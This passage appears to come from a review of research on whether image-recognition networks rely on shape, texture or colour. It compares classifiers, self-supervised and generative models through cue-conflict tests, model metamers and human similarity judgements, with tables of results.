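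They therefore weakened one property at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. To disrupt local shape, they cut each photograph into a 6-by-6 grid and shuffled the tiles. To reduce texture, they used a filter that smooths surfaces but mostly spares strong edges. To remove colour, they converted the photograph to greyscale. The table shows accuracy as a percentage of accuracy on the original photographs.

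| Observer | Tiles shuffled | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXt | 60.6% | 91.0% | 96.1% |
| ViT | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| CLIP | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

ResNet-50 with basic training lost almost three-quarters of its accuracy when the tiles were shuffled. Shuffling barely affects colour and texture statistics, so those statistics alone can't account for most of its correct answers. The ViT and ConvNeXt lost only 2 to 4% of their accuracy when colour was removed, so they seem to make little use of colour here. Both are smaller relatives of the classifiers in which Mahaut and Baroni saw grouping by colour decline.

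The test may understate the use of colour, because it has only 16 broad categories, such as "bird" and "truck", and consists mostly of photographs that a ResNet-50 had classified very confidently. Colour mattered much more to ResNet-50s trained on medical images, which generally lost a lot of accuracy in greyscale. Those trained on aerial and satellite images were the most sensitive to smoothing. A small loss of accuracy after smoothing is also weak evidence that a network ignores texture, because the filter left about half of the texture in place by Burgert and colleagues' measures.

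*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) also questions the original test. Versions of OpenCLIP showed no clear preference for shape on the conflict images but a consistent one on the paper's own benchmark. In both OpenCLIP and DINOv2, greater sensitivity to either shape or texture was associated with higher ImageNet accuracy, which a single score that trades one off against the other would hide.

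### Self-supervised networks and augmentation

Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2020), in *On the surprising similarities between supervised and self-supervised models*, gave the conflict images to eight self-supervised convolutional networks and 24 classifiers. Most of the self-supervised networks relied on texture as strongly as typical classifiers did, which suggests that training on labels is not the main reason for this reliance. The three versions of SimCLR followed texture less often, in 58.3% to 61.2% of their decisions, but so did Inception-V3, a classifier, at 60.7%.

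The two groups also made mistakes on the same images. To measure this, the researchers used Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two networks agree on an image if both are right or both are wrong. If each is right on 60% of images, they agree on 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% by chance. κ is the agreement above chance divided by the most there could be, so if they agree on 76%, κ is 0.24 / 0.48 = 0.5. On conflict images, outlines and silhouettes, self-supervised networks and classifiers agreed with each other about as much as networks within either group did, and much more than networks agreed with people.

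Hermann and colleagues also trained a classifier with SimCLR's augmentations, to separate the effect of the objective from that of augmentation. All the networks in the table are ResNet-50s. The rotation network learned to detect how far an image had been turned, the exemplar network learned to match altered copies of the same photograph, and BigBiGAN is a generative model with an encoder.

| Training | Answers matching shape | Answers matching texture | Shape bias |
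|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 13.5% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Labels, SimCLR's augmentations | 23.1% | 34.0% | 40.4% |
| SimCLR | 17.3% | 29.4% | 37.0% |
| Rotation | 14.2% | 29.8% | 32.3% |
| BigBiGAN | 17.7% | 37.7% | 31.9% |
| Exemplar | 7.5% | 44.7% | 14.4% |

With the same augmentations, the classifier relied on shape slightly more than SimCLR did. SimCLR's advantage over an ordinary classifier in this test can therefore be attributed to its augmentations. The table also shows a weakness of shape bias as a measure, because the rotation network scored 10 points higher than the ordinary classifier but matched the shape hardly more often. It mainly gave fewer texture answers, perhaps because it was worse at recognising images in general, with an ImageNet accuracy of 44.4%, against 75.8% for the ordinary classifier.

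Augmentation alone could even switch a classifier's preference from texture to shape. Adding colour distortion, blur and noise in turn raised its shape bias from 19.5% to 36.1%. Requiring crops to cover at least 64% of the photograph raised it to 48.7%, probably because a small crop often cuts through an animal's outline but still shows its fur. Applying the alterations to more of the images and training for longer raised it to 62.2% but lowered ImageNet accuracy by 5.5 points. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) also changes the network's training input, in this case to imitate how human vision develops.

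### The label-trained output head

A serious objection to comparing self-supervised networks with classifiers in this way is that the self-supervised networks' answers also depend on an added output layer. Geirhos and colleagues and Hermann and colleagues both froze the encoders and trained new output layers on ImageNet labels. If an encoder represents both the cat's outline and the elephant's skin, the new layer will favour whichever better predicts ImageNet labels. Two encoders that keep different information could therefore give the same texture-based answers.

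The rotation and exemplar networks differed by 18 points even though their heads were trained on the same labels, so the head doesn't determine everything. But it can have a large effect, as two results for CLIP show. CLIP needs no label-trained head, because it picks the category whose written prompt best matches the image. *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers* (Jaini, Clark and Geirhos, 2023) lists a shape bias of 80% for CLIP with one prompt per category and 57% with 80 prompts. Changing the prompts doesn't change how CLIP represents the image, so the same encoder can look strongly or only slightly biased towards shape depending on how its output is turned into an answer.

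Jaini, Clark and Geirhos also obtained answers from image generators without training a head. For a diffusion model, they added noise to the test image and had the model remove it once for each category, guided by a prompt such as "A bad photo of a cat". The answer was the category whose reconstruction came closest to the test image:

answer = the y that minimises E[ w ‖x − x̂(x + noise, y)‖² ]

Here x is the test image, x̂ is the reconstruction guided by category y, and w is a weight that depends on the amount of noise. E is an average over many noisy versions.

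| Model | Type | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|
| Imagen | Diffusion on pixels | 99% |
| Stable Diffusion | Diffusion on compressed images | 93% |
| Parti | Predicts image tokens in sequence | 92% |
| ViT-22B | Classifier with 22 billion parameters | 87% |
| ViT-L | Classifier trained on ImageNet-21K | 42% |
| ResNet-50 | Classifier trained on ImageNet | 21% |

Imagen has to represent texture to draw it, yet it almost always classified images by shape. This is the opposite of a classifier that labels images by texture and then stops grouping them by it. One reason may be that Imagen's reconstructions usually lacked the conflicting texture, so the comparison depended on the outline. Imagen also received images of only 64 by 64 pixels, which blurs fine texture.

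Jaini and colleagues suspected that the noise in diffusion training was important for shape bias, because it hides fine texture before it hides large shapes. A ResNet-50 trained on noisy images had a shape bias of 57%, and 78% when the test images were noisy too, partly because the noise left little texture visible in them. Noise can't explain Parti's 92%, since Parti isn't a diffusion model. All three generators also learned from captions and differ from the classifiers in size and training data, so their high scores can't be credited to generative training alone.

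### Images that match at a late layer

Some tests avoid the head by working directly on a layer. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, used feature inversion on natural photographs. They started from white noise and deliberately did nothing to make the results look natural. They called each resulting image a metamer, after the term for physically different colours that look identical to people. The network's responses to a metamer match its responses to the original photograph from the chosen layer to the output.

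People then chose which of 16 categories each metamer belonged to. Metamers from the early layers of ten object-recognition networks closely resembled the original photographs and were easy to recognise. For metamers from the last layers, people's accuracy was close to chance and many of the images looked like noise, although the networks still gave them the same label as the originals.

Four self-supervised networks, including SimCLR and BYOL, showed the same decline. Some had more recognisable metamers than a classifier of the same architecture in the middle layers, but not in the final ones. Feather and colleagues trained linear classifiers on these networks mainly to check the metamers. Only the metamers for the final output stage had to match a linear classifier's scores, so a head trained on labels can't explain the decline in earlier layers.

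A photograph of a spaniel and an image that looks like noise presumably differ greatly in edge density and texture complexity. If their representations nearly match in a late layer, that layer is insensitive to some very large differences in low-level statistics, whether or not the network was trained on labels. This seems to conflict with the idea that self-supervised networks reliably preserve such statistics through their final layers. But the noise-like images are unlike any photograph, and a layer that represents one almost as it does a spaniel could still separate a green lawn from a brown one. The match is also only approximate, with correlations close to 1, and a sensitive decoder might detect the remaining difference.

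Much of this insensitivity is specific to each network. When Feather and colleagues showed late-layer metamers from one standard or self-supervised network to other networks, the other networks mostly failed to recognise them too. This was true even of networks trained for the same purpose, which suggests that the objective alone doesn't determine which differences a layer ignores. Metamers became easier to recognise after adversarial training, in which a network also learns from images with tiny changes chosen to fool it. Training on the repainted version of ImageNet made no difference, so a preference for texture isn't the cause.

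Later work suggests that the noise-like appearance of late-layer metamers depends partly on the search method. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) confirms that late-layer metamers of single networks are unrecognisable, but finds that an image optimised to match several networks at once can look natural. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) uses a gradient-free search for images as different as possible from the original. Other networks recognised the late-layer images it found for standard networks far better than they recognised metamers, even though these images were farther from the original photographs. A layer may therefore ignore many kinds of difference, with gradient descent finding only the noise-like ones.

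### Judging small distortions

Another test without a head compares a network's distances between images with human judgements of similarity. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (Zhang, Isola and colleagues, 2018) introduced BAPPS, a dataset of 484,000 human judgements of small image patches. In the main task, people saw a patch of 64 by 64 pixels and two distorted copies, for instance one blurred and one with shifted colours, and chose the copy closer to the original. The patches are too small to show much of an object, so the judgements mostly concern low-level properties.

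To get a network's choice, the researchers computed

d(x, x₀) = Σ over layers of the average over positions of ‖ŷ(x) − ŷ(x₀)‖²

where ŷ is the list of activations at one position, scaled to length 1. The network "chooses" the copy at the smaller distance. If four of five people preferred one copy, choosing it scores 0.8 and choosing the other 0.2. Even a person can't score 100% on average, because people disagree.

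| How distance was measured | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| Pixel by pixel | 63.2% |
| VGG trained on labels | 67.0% |
| AlexNet trained on labels | 68.9% |
| Another person | 73.9% |

Self-supervised versions of AlexNet matched human similarity judgements about as well as the classifiers did. They were trained to solve jigsaw puzzles, predict some colour channels from others or generate images. An untrained network did much worse. Training with or without labels therefore leaves a network sensitive to low-level differences in roughly the way people are. However, Zhang and colleagues added up distances from several layers, so the scores are weak evidence about the last layer alone.

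Kumar, Houlsby and colleagues (2022), in *Do better ImageNet classifiers assess perceptual similarity better?*, tested 722 networks trained on ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels and found that more accurate classifiers agree more with people's similarity judgements only up to a modest accuracy. A six-layer ResNet scored 69.1%. ResNet-18, with an ImageNet accuracy of 52.0%, scored 68.5%, and EfficientNet-B5, with an accuracy of 66.3%, scored 67.2%. Scores also fell within a single training run, where ResNet-50 reached 69.7% after a few passes through the images and ended at 68.2%. These differences are small, but an untrained network and AlexNet differ by less than five points.

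Kumar and colleagues tested whether good classifiers become less sensitive to distortions that don't affect the label. For patches on which all the judges agreed, they measured sensitivity by subtracting the network's distance to the copy that people found closer from its distance to the other copy, then averaging the results. Networks that agreed less with people were not less sensitive by this measure. In ResNet-200, the average stayed fairly constant through training while agreement with people declined. The network still responded to the distortions but increasingly ranked them differently from people, for example by counting a blur as a smaller change than a slight shift.

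The decline also appeared before the last layers. When Kumar and colleagues scored the four stages of their ResNets separately, the third stage matched people's judgements best at every network depth, but even at that stage the deeper, more accurate ResNets did worse than shallow ones. Training on fewer classes narrowed the gap between ResNet-6 and ResNet-200 without closing it, so the need to make fine distinctions between classes explains at most part of the decline.

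All 722 networks were classifiers, so a similar decline might occur as self-supervised networks improve. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) notes that features from CLIP, DINO and MAE match human judgements of semantic similarity well. However, a network could agree with people about which photographs show similar things and still rank blurs and colour shifts differently. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) extends the BAPPS test to models ranging from generative to discriminative, and argues that models between the two extremes match people most closely.
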